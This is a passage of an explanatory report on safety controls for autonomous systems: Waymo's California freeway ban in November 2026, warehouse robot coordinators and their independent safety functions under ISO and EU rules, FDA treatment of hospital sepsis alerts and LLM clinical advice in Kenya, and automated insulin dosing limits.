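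The law firm Covington points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk" and leave the DMV wide discretion over permits. Two companies could therefore face different standards without either knowing. Some commenters made the opposite complaint, that the rules require more than industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600, but the DMV rejected that objection. Covington also notes that the rules may not last, since the California Teamsters have vowed to sue and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

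The DMV may request more information and consult outside experts, which partly makes up for the missing evidence. It could routinely choose three or four claims from each application and ask for all the evidence behind them. Reviewers would not have to read thousands of pages, and the company would not know in advance which claims they would choose.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

The DMV restricted Waymo's service a little over six months after it adopted the rules. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reported 13 earlier incidents of Waymo's cars driving into freeway work zones, in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and filed a recall, which meant a software update. It restarted freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, with California to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are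 starting to run on freeways again*.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that its cars hit nothing there.

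On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the commercial service and driverless testing. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The rules use the same term, so the DMV appears to have used its power to impose restrictions immediately.

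The DMV acted six days after the first incident, and Waymo's cars could still use freeways until then. A suspension with the usual notice would have taken at least a month. The narrower power also let the DMV bar the cars from freeways without stopping service on city streets. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. As of 18 November, the DMV had not said when it would decide, and the ban was apparently still in force in early December. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

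The failure of the earlier fix matters more than the speed of the order. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo's software update had evidently not solved the problem, and nobody found that out before the cars returned to the freeways.

A software fix can pass a test and still make too many errors in service. Suppose the new software passes 300 closures without an error. If its true error rate were 1 in 100, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore rules out only error rates above roughly 1%, and a fleet that meets 500 closures a month could still enter five of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 closures without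 an error, many of them in simulation. It would also need evidence that the simulated closures resemble real ones.

Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests a common cause, perhaps an outdated map or a type of barrier that the software misreads. Thirty thousand tests with another type of barrier would not reveal the second problem, so the tests have to vary the barriers, cones, signs, lighting and lane layouts.

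### Waymo's crash record is evidence for a different claim

By Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars have had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer serious ones. Fortune reported that the injury comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. No company could collect that much evidence in a permit test.

The record provides evidence of safety on the average mile, but little evidence of safety in rare situations. An 82% reduction means 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a freeway work zone, and Waymo's cars are 1,000 times as likely to injure someone there as a human driver is on an average mile. This would add one crash to the 18 and lower the reduction to 81%. Waymo's cars could therefore be extremely dangerous to road workers with almost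 no change in the overall figure.

The record also includes only crashes. It omits the three cars near Burlingame, which hit nobody, and the ambulance that a stopped Waymo car delayed during the blackout, although that delay could have killed a patient. Another 270 million ordinary miles might not produce any of the evidence needed to show that the fleet as a whole is safe. That evidence has to come from drills, reply times under load and tests with the connection cut.

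Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways is justified until the DMV has reviewed the company's evidence. The people at greatest risk from another incursion are construction workers on foot, and the DMV could not yet tell how often the cars would drive in among them. But trips take longer without freeways, and some passengers will switch to human drivers. If Waymo's cars are as safe on freeways as their overall record suggests, the ban will cause some injuries that the cars would have prevented. The DMV should therefore decide quickly once Waymo submits its evidence, and should not close freeways for long over a minor fault.

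## Warehouse robots directed by a central AI system

A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is without endangering anyone, unlike a robotaxi on an elevated road. Its operator also controls the building and decides who may walk on the floor. This makes it easier to split the work between a central system, which may be an AI model that makes mistakes, and a simpler safety function on each robot. The central system plans the traffic, and the safety function can overrule it.

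### How the central system runs the fleet

In Amazon's warehouses, a central coordinator sends each robot its tasks. On some floors, robots carry whole shelves of goods to workstations, where employees pick out the items. On others, they take single parcels to the right chute. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, models the floor as a network of locations. At each location, a robot can move on, turn, load, unload or wait. With hundreds of robots on a floor, small delays can grow into congestion and deadlock.

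DeepFleet is a group of AI models that Amazon trained on the movements of its robots. Amazon announced it in 2025, when it had just deployed its millionth robot in a network of more than 300 facilities. Amazon said DeepFleet would coordinate the robots and improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. In May 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, still gave that figure.

The paper does not test that claim, because its experiments measured how well the models predict traffic, not how well they direct it. Amazon Robotics compared four designs on seven warehouse floors that it had left out of the training data. Each model predicted the robots' movements for the next 60 seconds. The most accurate design overall predicted paths that were off by 8.7 metres on average. It was much better at predicting congestion. Its estimate of the share of travel time that robots lose by delaying one another was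 off by only 3.4%, so if the true share was 20%, it would have predicted about 19.3% or 20.7%. The worst design's estimate was off by 187%, and its predictions had robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next.

An error of several metres matters little in a traffic forecast, but a robot needs far more precise information to avoid hitting someone's leg.

### The safety function on each robot

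Each robot has its own obstacle detection, often a laser scanner close to the floor, and its own speed limit and emergency stop. If the central system sends a robot down an aisle where someone is kneeling, the scanner detects the person and the robot brakes, whatever its instructions. Like an order limit on a trading program, this check works even if no one knows why the system chose that route.

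Detection only helps if the robot can stop within the distance that the scanner covers:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a robot's scanner detects people up to two metres away, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second it stops within 1.6 metres. At 3 metres per second it needs 3.15 metres, so it would hit a person even after detecting them. The speed limit in this example therefore has to be about 2.2 metres per second, and the central AI system must not be able to raise it.

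Machine-safety engineers grade the reliability of such a function by its performance level, defined in ISO 13849-1. The grade depends on how often the function has a dangerous failure, which leaves it unable to act when someone needs it.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The grade also depends on whether the function has a second channel in case the first fails, how well it tests itself, and whether one fault could disable both channels.

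ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), is the international standard for driverless trucks in workplaces, from automated guided vehicles to small "bots".

ISO 3691-4 requires person detection to meet performance level d. The truck has to stop before any rigid part of it reaches a person. Testers check this with two cylinders. One is 7 centimetres wide and stands 40 centimetres tall, roughly like a lower leg. The other is 20 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres long and lies across the truck's path, like someone who has fallen.

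Level d still allows some failures. In a warehouse with 500 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, the robots work 3 million hours in total, and up to three could lose their person detection in a year. Someone gets hurt only if they step in front of such a robot before a self-test or a technician finds the fault.

The performance level also does not show whether the designers chose the right things to detect. A scanner that sweeps a flat plane at ankle height can work perfectly and still miss a worker leaning out from a ladder.

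### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

The online supermarket Ocado has its largest automated warehouse in Erith, southeast London. Robots there run along rails on top of a grid of stacked boxes and lift out groceries. Staff stay off the grid while the robots are moving, so the barrier around it replaces the person detection used elsewhere.

On 16 July 2021 three robots collided on the grid and started a fire. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), staff evacuated the building, the sprinklers came on, and nobody was hurt. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. The site was delivering orders again two days later, and robots were operating on the grid again within ten days.

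Davey (2021) reported that the fire nonetheless cost Ocado's retail business about £35 million in lost revenue. This figure excludes burnt equipment. Ocado Group later recorded £6.4 million of insurance income related to the fire.

Ocado said its fire protection measures had contained the damage and that it had introduced many of them after a safety review in 2019. Earlier that year, a fire that *Ocado shares hit after fire at Erith warehouse* attributes to an electrical fault had destroyed its Andover warehouse. The much smaller damage at Erith suggests the measures worked, although the two fires started differently. In its statement, Ocado did not explain why the robots collided or how the collision caused a fire, and it announced no new measures to prevent collisions.

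Keeping people off the grid protected them from the robots, but it did not stop the robots from hitting one another. A reservation rule can prevent such collisions by barring a robot from any square that another robot occupies or has reserved. If a simple program outside the coordinator enforces the rule, it will block a bad route regardless of how the coordinator arrived at it. The program will not help if a robot's brakes fail or it reports the wrong position, so the warehouse also needs sprinklers and barriers to contain any fire that a collision starts.

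### Deadlocks, late medicines and work rates

A reservation rule can cause a deadlock. Suppose four robots stand on four squares that form a block, and each needs to move to the next square clockwise. Every square is occupied, so the rule lets none of them move. Other robots queue behind them until none can back out. The warehouse comes to a standstill even though all the safety functions are working correctly. The coordinator needs to detect when a group of robots has stopped moving, and staff need a safe way onto the floor to free them.

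The coordinator can also deliver the wrong goods first while keeping the robots moving. Suppose a warehouse stocks medicines alongside ordinary goods, and a hospital urgently orders an antibiotic stored in a distant aisle. A robot needs six minutes to fetch it, and could bring three other items in that time. A coordinator trained to maximise items per hour will choose the three items, and if ordinary orders keep coming in, the antibiotic may never leave the shelf. The operator could prevent this with a rule outside the coordinator, such as one that gives the next free robot to any urgent order that has waited ten minutes.

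Faster robots can also make people work faster. If a picker handles 300 items an hour and has to wait for the robots, cutting the time between deliveries by 10% raises the rate to 333. Over an eight-hour shift, that adds about 270 reaches and lifts. The extra strain may injure the picker even if no robot comes near them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, partly addresses this. It requires designers to minimise the operator's fatigue and stress, taking into account principles such as "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". This duty falls on the manufacturer, not on the employer who sets the targets, but labour law can apply to the employer. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and it bans quotas that keep workers from taking their breaks. A coordinator that sends more shelves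 to faster pickers might also count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it allocates tasks according to individual behaviour.

| Failure | Does a robot's person detection prevent it? | Do machine-safety rules address it? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot hits a person | Yes, if the speed limit also works | Yes, in ISO 3691-4 and the Machinery Regulation |
| Robots collide and start a fire | No | Yes, makers must design against fire and assess how machines interact |
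| Deadlock or congestion | No | Only if it endangers someone |
| Urgent goods arrive late | No | No |
| The pace of work injures staff | No | Partly, through the design principle on work rates |

### What the EU requires of machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires autonomous mobile machines to keep their safety functions separate from the coordinator. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor orders an action. The machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard.

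The regulation also covers "self-evolving behaviour", its term for machine-learning systems whose behaviour can change. Several requirements limit what such a machine may do:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
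- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The European Union requires an independent body to assess any learning system that itself performs a safety function, because such systems are data-dependent, opaque, autonomous and connected. Software that cannot learn is exempt from this requirement. A learned camera system that decides whether to brake for a person needs the assessment, but a learned coordinator that only plans routes does not need it on this ground. Companies that build robots for their own warehouses, as Amazon does, have the same duties as manufacturers that sell them.

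A laser scanner stops a robot for a stray cardboard box as well as for a foot. A camera model might learn to tell them apart and keep traffic moving, which is a good reason to want a learned safety function. But it is hard to show that such a model is reliable enough. Engineers can estimate how often a conventional scanner fails from the known failure rates of its parts, but they have no similar rates for estimating how often a model will mistake a kneeling worker for a box. A company would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous error to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the model makes fewer than one per million hours. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to complete those hours. If the company retrained the model in the meantime, the earlier hours would not be clear evidence about the new version.

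### The dispute over frozen models and deadlines

It is still unclear whether a model counts as self-evolving if its developer trains it once and then freezes it. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that most machine-learning components count, even frozen ones, because they evolved during training. Intertek earns money from certification, so it has an interest in a broad reading. One could equally argue that a frozen model falls under the regulation's exemption for software that cannot learn. The broad reading is safer, since a frozen model can misjudge an unfamiliar scene just as badly as one that is still learning.

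The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to settle such questions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Expert Group approved draft chapters on four other topics on 5 November 2026. The guide's editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions and were still working on the text about autonomous mobile machines.

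The EU has already changed the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists a correction that moved the starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027, a 2024 amendment on emergency supplies, and the July 2026 amendment that stopped the EU AI Act's rules from applying directly to machinery. Until machinery standards for AI exist, the European Parliament and Council let manufacturers rely on standards written for the AI Act, most of which are also late.

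Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because AI increasingly performs functions that protect workers from serious injury. The concern is fair, but the Machinery Regulation's own requirements for learning systems still take effect in January 2027. Existing fleets may be the larger gap. Machines already on the market by then can remain in use, and a later software update requires a new assessment only if it was not planned by the manufacturer, makes the machine more dangerous, and calls for new protective measures. An operator could therefore replace the AI that coordinates an old fleet without needing a new assessment.

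Several industry associations want to delay the independent assessment of AI safety functions until at least 24 months after the Commission completes its guidance on them. The ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposes any delay, and none of the amendments up to the end of July 2026 included one. The associations' concern is reasonable, because a manufacturer cannot yet be sure whether its frozen model needs an assessment. But the manufacturer can sell robots in the meantime if it uses a conventional scanner to detect people and leaves the learned model to plan the routes.

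## Hospital sepsis alerts and the legal line between advice and action

A hospital's sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection that damages the organs. A doctor or nurse then decides what to do, whereas trading programs, robotaxis and warehouse robots act by themselves. Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds that sepsis alerts do not qualify for this exemption, partly because staff have too little time to check them.

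### How advice changes who gets care first

Staff can easily miss the early signs of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Alert software therefore keeps recalculating each patient's risk score from their electronic records and notifies staff when the score passes a threshold. A nurse then checks the patient, a doctor may order blood cultures, and the patient may get antibiotics before the results arrive.

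The alert takes no action itself, but it changes the order in which staff see patients. If an emergency department has one free doctor and that doctor sees the flagged patient first, someone with chest pain waits longer. Most flagged patients do not have sepsis, and some get antibiotics they do not need, which can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. A lower alert threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

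### What the 2021 study of Epic's model found

Epic, a US health records company, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

| | Hospital stays |
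|---|---|
| Sepsis occurred | 2,552 |
| The score passed the alert threshold | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Sepsis occurred and the model flagged it | 843 |
| Sepsis occurred and the model missed it | 1,709 (67% of cases) |

About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. On an average day during the ten-and-a-half-month study, the model flagged 22 patients, fewer than three of whom had sepsis, and missed five others who had it.

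Staff also learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Among the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of these 183.

Epic objected that the researchers had used a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That could explain the false alarms but not the missed cases, because a higher threshold would have missed more cases. Epic also cited a smaller study in South Carolina, in which its system was associated with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients.

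The AUROC, a measure that does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled several studies and found 0.65.

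Frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. It was running the same model on a different patient population. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of sepsis alerts in a children's intensive care unit, and that alerts often came after staff had already recognised the sepsis.

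### The second version and its rivals

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after the new version went live. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

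With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff who answered every alert would handle 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

The results also varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model cannot score such patients reliably. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

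Studies of two rival tools provide some evidence on deaths. A 2022 study of TREWS at five hospitals, by Adams and colleagues, found that sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than those whose alert was not confirmed in that time, after adjustment for differences between the groups. A 2024 study by Boussina and colleagues found that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER. Neither study assigned patients at random. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster for patients who are easier to treat, and care in San Diego may have improved for reasons other than COMPOSER. But both results suggest that the benefit of an alert depends heavily on how staff respond to it.

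### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on how clinicians respond to a language model comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before continuing, though they don't have to change their decision.

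*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which group they came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study and OpenAI paid for it, but the blind rating limits how far this could have skewed the results.

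At first the clinicians mostly ignored the tool. The final signal was still red in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the other group, where the software ran without showing its output. Penda then made several changes:

- It cut the response time to under three seconds on average.
- Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others.
- Managers told each clinician how often they left a signal red and how they ranked among their peers.

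The share fell to 20% in one group and stayed at 40% in the other. Timing also mattered in earlier tests. When the signal came only as the patient left for the pharmacy, clinicians had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to take it back.

Ranking clinicians in this way is risky because it rewards them for clearing a red signal even when the advice behind it is wrong. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when an earlier version of the tool was in use, and found harmful advice in 115. In 67 of those cases, the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. Some clinicians may have had the same wrong idea already, but they did not stop most of the harmful advice. Yet clinicians changed nothing after seeing the tool's output in 62% of all the records, so they can evidently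 ignore good advice from the tool and still accept bad advice from it.

A randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers followed between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and the trial was too small to detect a modest one. But expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as better.

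The experts also examined 1,000 cases with a red signal. They considered the advice mostly or definitely safe in 92% of them and unsafe to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice of how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

### When US law treats advice as a medical device

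In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria below, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The last column applies them to a sepsis alert.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Passes with single lab results, fails with hourly heart rates |
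| 2. Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as records and guidelines | Passes with ordinary record data |
| 3. Purpose | Support a health professional's decision without directing it | Fails |
| 4. Review | Let the professional independently check the basis of the advice | Fails |

The fourth criterion matters most for the line between advice and action because it concerns whether the clinician can really decide. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software uses, how they built and tested it, and where it performs poorly. The software should also show what is known about the patient and which data are missing. The clinician can then rely on their own judgement rather than mainly on the software's recommendation.

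A clinician also needs time to review this information. The FDA therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, even if the basis for its advice is well explained. It reasons that time pressure increases automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt came. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or a stroke and alerts a health professional. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid regulation, but it is a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

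The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still says such software fails the third criterion, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to the National Law Review, the FDA had defended its stricter reading as recently as January 2025.

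The FDA also moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Urgent advice still fails the test, so it cannot benefit from the new leniency toward single recommendations. But the FDA sets no general cutoff for what counts as time-critical, so a developer whose software warns of a problem two days ahead cannot be sure whether the limit applies.

The FDA's focus on time is sensible, but its test is mainly whether clinicians could check the advice, not whether they do. The agency says only that developers may need to test this with users "in some cases". Penda's clinicians had the authority to reject any recommendation, but they still let harmful ones into their notes.

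### If the alert could order antibiotics

Suppose a hospital changes its sepsis alert so that the software orders antibiotics and moves the patient to the front of the queue by itself. Its emergency department sees 1,000 patients a week, of whom 40 have sepsis. The alert flags 120 patients, and 24 of them have sepsis. (These numbers are invented, but the accuracy is similar to that of Epic's second version.)

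When the alert only advises, clinicians examine the 96 flagged patients without sepsis. If they recognise seven in eight of the false alarms, 12 patients get unnecessary antibiotics. When the alert starts treatment itself, all 96 get them, which is eight times as many, even though the model is no less accurate.

The threshold is also wrong for the new job. Acting on an alert is worthwhile only if

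chance of sepsis > harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + benefit of a correct alert)

Suppose catching a case does 20 units of good and a needless examination does 1 unit of harm. Examining a patient then makes sense if the chance of sepsis is above 1/21, or about 5%. If needlessly giving a patient antibiotics and moving them to the front of the queue does 5 units of harm, those actions make sense only if the chance is above 5/25, or 20%. The flagged patients have a 20% chance on average, so those just above the alert threshold have less. They are worth examining, but the software should not treat them automatically.

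The usual way of measuring accuracy also becomes unreliable when the software can order treatment. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if their organs were failing and staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. They warned that alerts may prompt these steps and so make the model look more accurate than it is. If the software orders the antibiotics itself, its order helps meet the definition of sepsis, so a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason could count as a correct alert.

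The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses the medicines a patient has received as an input. If antibiotics raise the score, an automatic order for them could make the patient look sicker at the next calculation.

The hospital therefore needs new evidence. It could first run the acting version silently and record what the software would have ordered. Physicians who have not seen the score would then judge from the charts whether those patients needed antibiotics. If the results are good, a randomised trial could compare the acting version with the advisory one. The trial would have to count deaths, drug reactions and waiting times for everyone in the department, because moving flagged patients ahead can harm others, and measures of the alert's accuracy do not include this harm. For example, if three flagged patients move ahead of a person with a heart attack and the only doctor spends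 15 minutes on each, that person waits 45 minutes longer.

A first dose cannot be taken back, so the main safeguards have to work before the order goes out:

| What could go wrong | Pre-action limit |
|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to the drug | Block the order and call a clinician |
| There is no blood count yet | Only advise |
| The score rises because of the software's own order | Allow one automatic order per patient |
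| An epidemic sets off hundreds of alerts | Cap orders and queue changes per hour, then only advise |
| Someone else needs help more urgently | Never move a patient ahead of those whom the triage nurse rated most urgent |

The cap would have mattered in April 2020. Michigan's nurses could complain about the extra alerts, but a system that acted on its own could have given antibiotics to many patients with viral infections. The hospital would also need to count orders every hour and have physicians regularly review a sample of cases, including patients the software did not flag.

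Going back to advice only is a reasonable safe state, as long as staff know at once. A nurse who believes the software has already ordered the antibiotics will not ask for them.

The hospital could also let the software take only some of these steps on its own. The software might order a blood test without review and prepare the antibiotic order for a doctor to approve. This would save time on every alert, and a false alarm would usually lead only to an unnecessary blood test.

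The version that acts would still legally be a medical device, as the alert already was. It would fail the third criterion even more clearly, because it replaces the clinician's judgement. But evidence that the alert is safe as advice would not support letting it act.

### Is advice that staff nearly always follow already action?

Some would object that the distinction between advice and action is artificial. They would argue that if doctors accept nearly every recommendation, the software in effect makes the decisions and should be regulated accordingly. The FDA accepts part of this argument when it regulates software that gives urgent advice as a device. ESMA goes further in trading and treats an order as algorithmic even if a trader has approved it.

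How often staff follow the advice is a poor test, however. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which five are wrong. One doctor rejects the five wrong ones and follows the rest, while another rejects five that were right. Both follow the advice 95% of the time, but only the first stops the errors. A low rate can mislead too. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red signals, although most of the advice was sound.

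A more useful measure is how much of the wrong advice clinicians stop under their normal workload. A hospital can test this with simulated patients and deliberately wrong advice. If clinicians stop very little of that advice, the objection is right, and the software should meet the same requirements as software that acts.

Even then, one difference remains when nurses are too busy to respond to alerts. If two nurses are looking after a full ward at night, a patient with sepsis may go untreated despite an advisory alert, while an acting system would start antibiotics. But the acting system would also treat every false alarm that night, and the nurses would have no time to notice.

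## Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. An automated insulin delivery system, also called a closed-loop system, automates part of this. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller (the dosing software) calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. The cycle typically repeats every five minutes, and nobody approves the individual doses. A system that only recommended doses would be impractical at this pace, because the user would have to approve about 96 of them during eight hours of sleep.

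Most controllers are conventional algorithms, not learned models. Most systems are hybrid, meaning users still enter their meals and the software handles the rest.

### From one reading to the next

Each cycle has six steps:

1. The sensor sends a glucose reading to the controller.
2. The controller forecasts where glucose is heading, often about half an hour ahead, from recent readings and the insulin already given.
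3. It calculates the dose that would bring glucose to the target.
4. A limit cuts the dose if it is too large, or blocks it if glucose is likely to fall too low.
5. The pump delivers the insulin and confirms the amount to the controller.
6. The next reading arrives, and the controller corrects its forecast.

### Why overdosing is the main hazard

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where changes lag behind those in the blood by several minutes. Insulin injected under the skin takes roughly an hour to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. An editorial summarised in ACP's *Closed-loop system offers better control than pump with sensor, six-month trial finds* (2019) named slow absorption and inaccurate sensors among the barriers to full automation.

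A simple controller could calculate each dose like this:

dose = (reading − target) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin − insulin still active

Suppose a user's reading at noon is 250 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The controller gives 140 ÷ 50 = 2.8 units. At 12:05 the sensor still shows 250, because the insulin has barely begun to work. The last term of the formula subtracts the 2.8 units already given, so the second dose is 2.8 − 2.8 = 0. Without that term, the controller would give another 2.8 units. The two doses together could lower glucose by 280, more than the user's 250, and the user would lose consciousness long before glucose reached zero.

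The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. If it gives too much, it can only stop, and the earlier doses keep lowering glucose. The user can eat sugar to counter this, but only if awake and able to eat. Giving too little is easier to correct, because the pump can give more at the next cycle and glucose usually rises slowly enough for this to work.

Stopping insulin delivery can also become dangerous within hours. Pumps use fast-acting insulin, so a user whose pump stops has no reserve and can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

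### Controllers that use learned models

Conventional controllers often use model predictive control, in which the software simulates how glucose would respond to different doses and picks the best one. AIDANET, an experimental system, replaces this calculation with a small neural network. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that Pryor and colleagues tested it in six adults for a week each. Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL 67.7% of the time, even though the users did not tell the system about their meals.

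The network imitates the original algorithm, so the researchers could compare the two dose by dose. In 99% of cases the doses differed by less than 0.032 units, and they never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. For the user in the example, 0.032 units would change glucose by less than 2 mg/dL, though twelve such errors in the same direction would add up to about 19 mg/dL. This comparison is a good way to test a learned controller because it can cover far more situations than a week with six people, but it cannot show that the original algorithm was right.

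Learned models might also spare users from entering meals. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a neural network that detects meals from the rise in glucose and gives insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals and took 25.9 minutes on average to do so, by which time glucose may already have climbed steeply. About one in six of its detections was false. Two units of insulin for a falsely detected meal could lower the example user's glucose from 120 to 20 mg/dL, so a meal detector needs its own tight dose limit.

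### The hard requirements

A maximum dose protects against errors that the formula cannot correct, such as a false reading. If the sensor shows 400 when the true value is 150, the formula gives 5.8 units, enough to kill. A cap of one unit an hour would limit the fall to about 50 mg/dL in the first hour, which leaves time for a correct reading. But if the 400 is real, the same cap would spread the dose over nearly six hours, so manufacturers must fit the limits to the user. Control-IQ, a controller made by the US company Tandem, gives at most one automatic correction dose an hour, and each dose is only 60% of the calculated amount.

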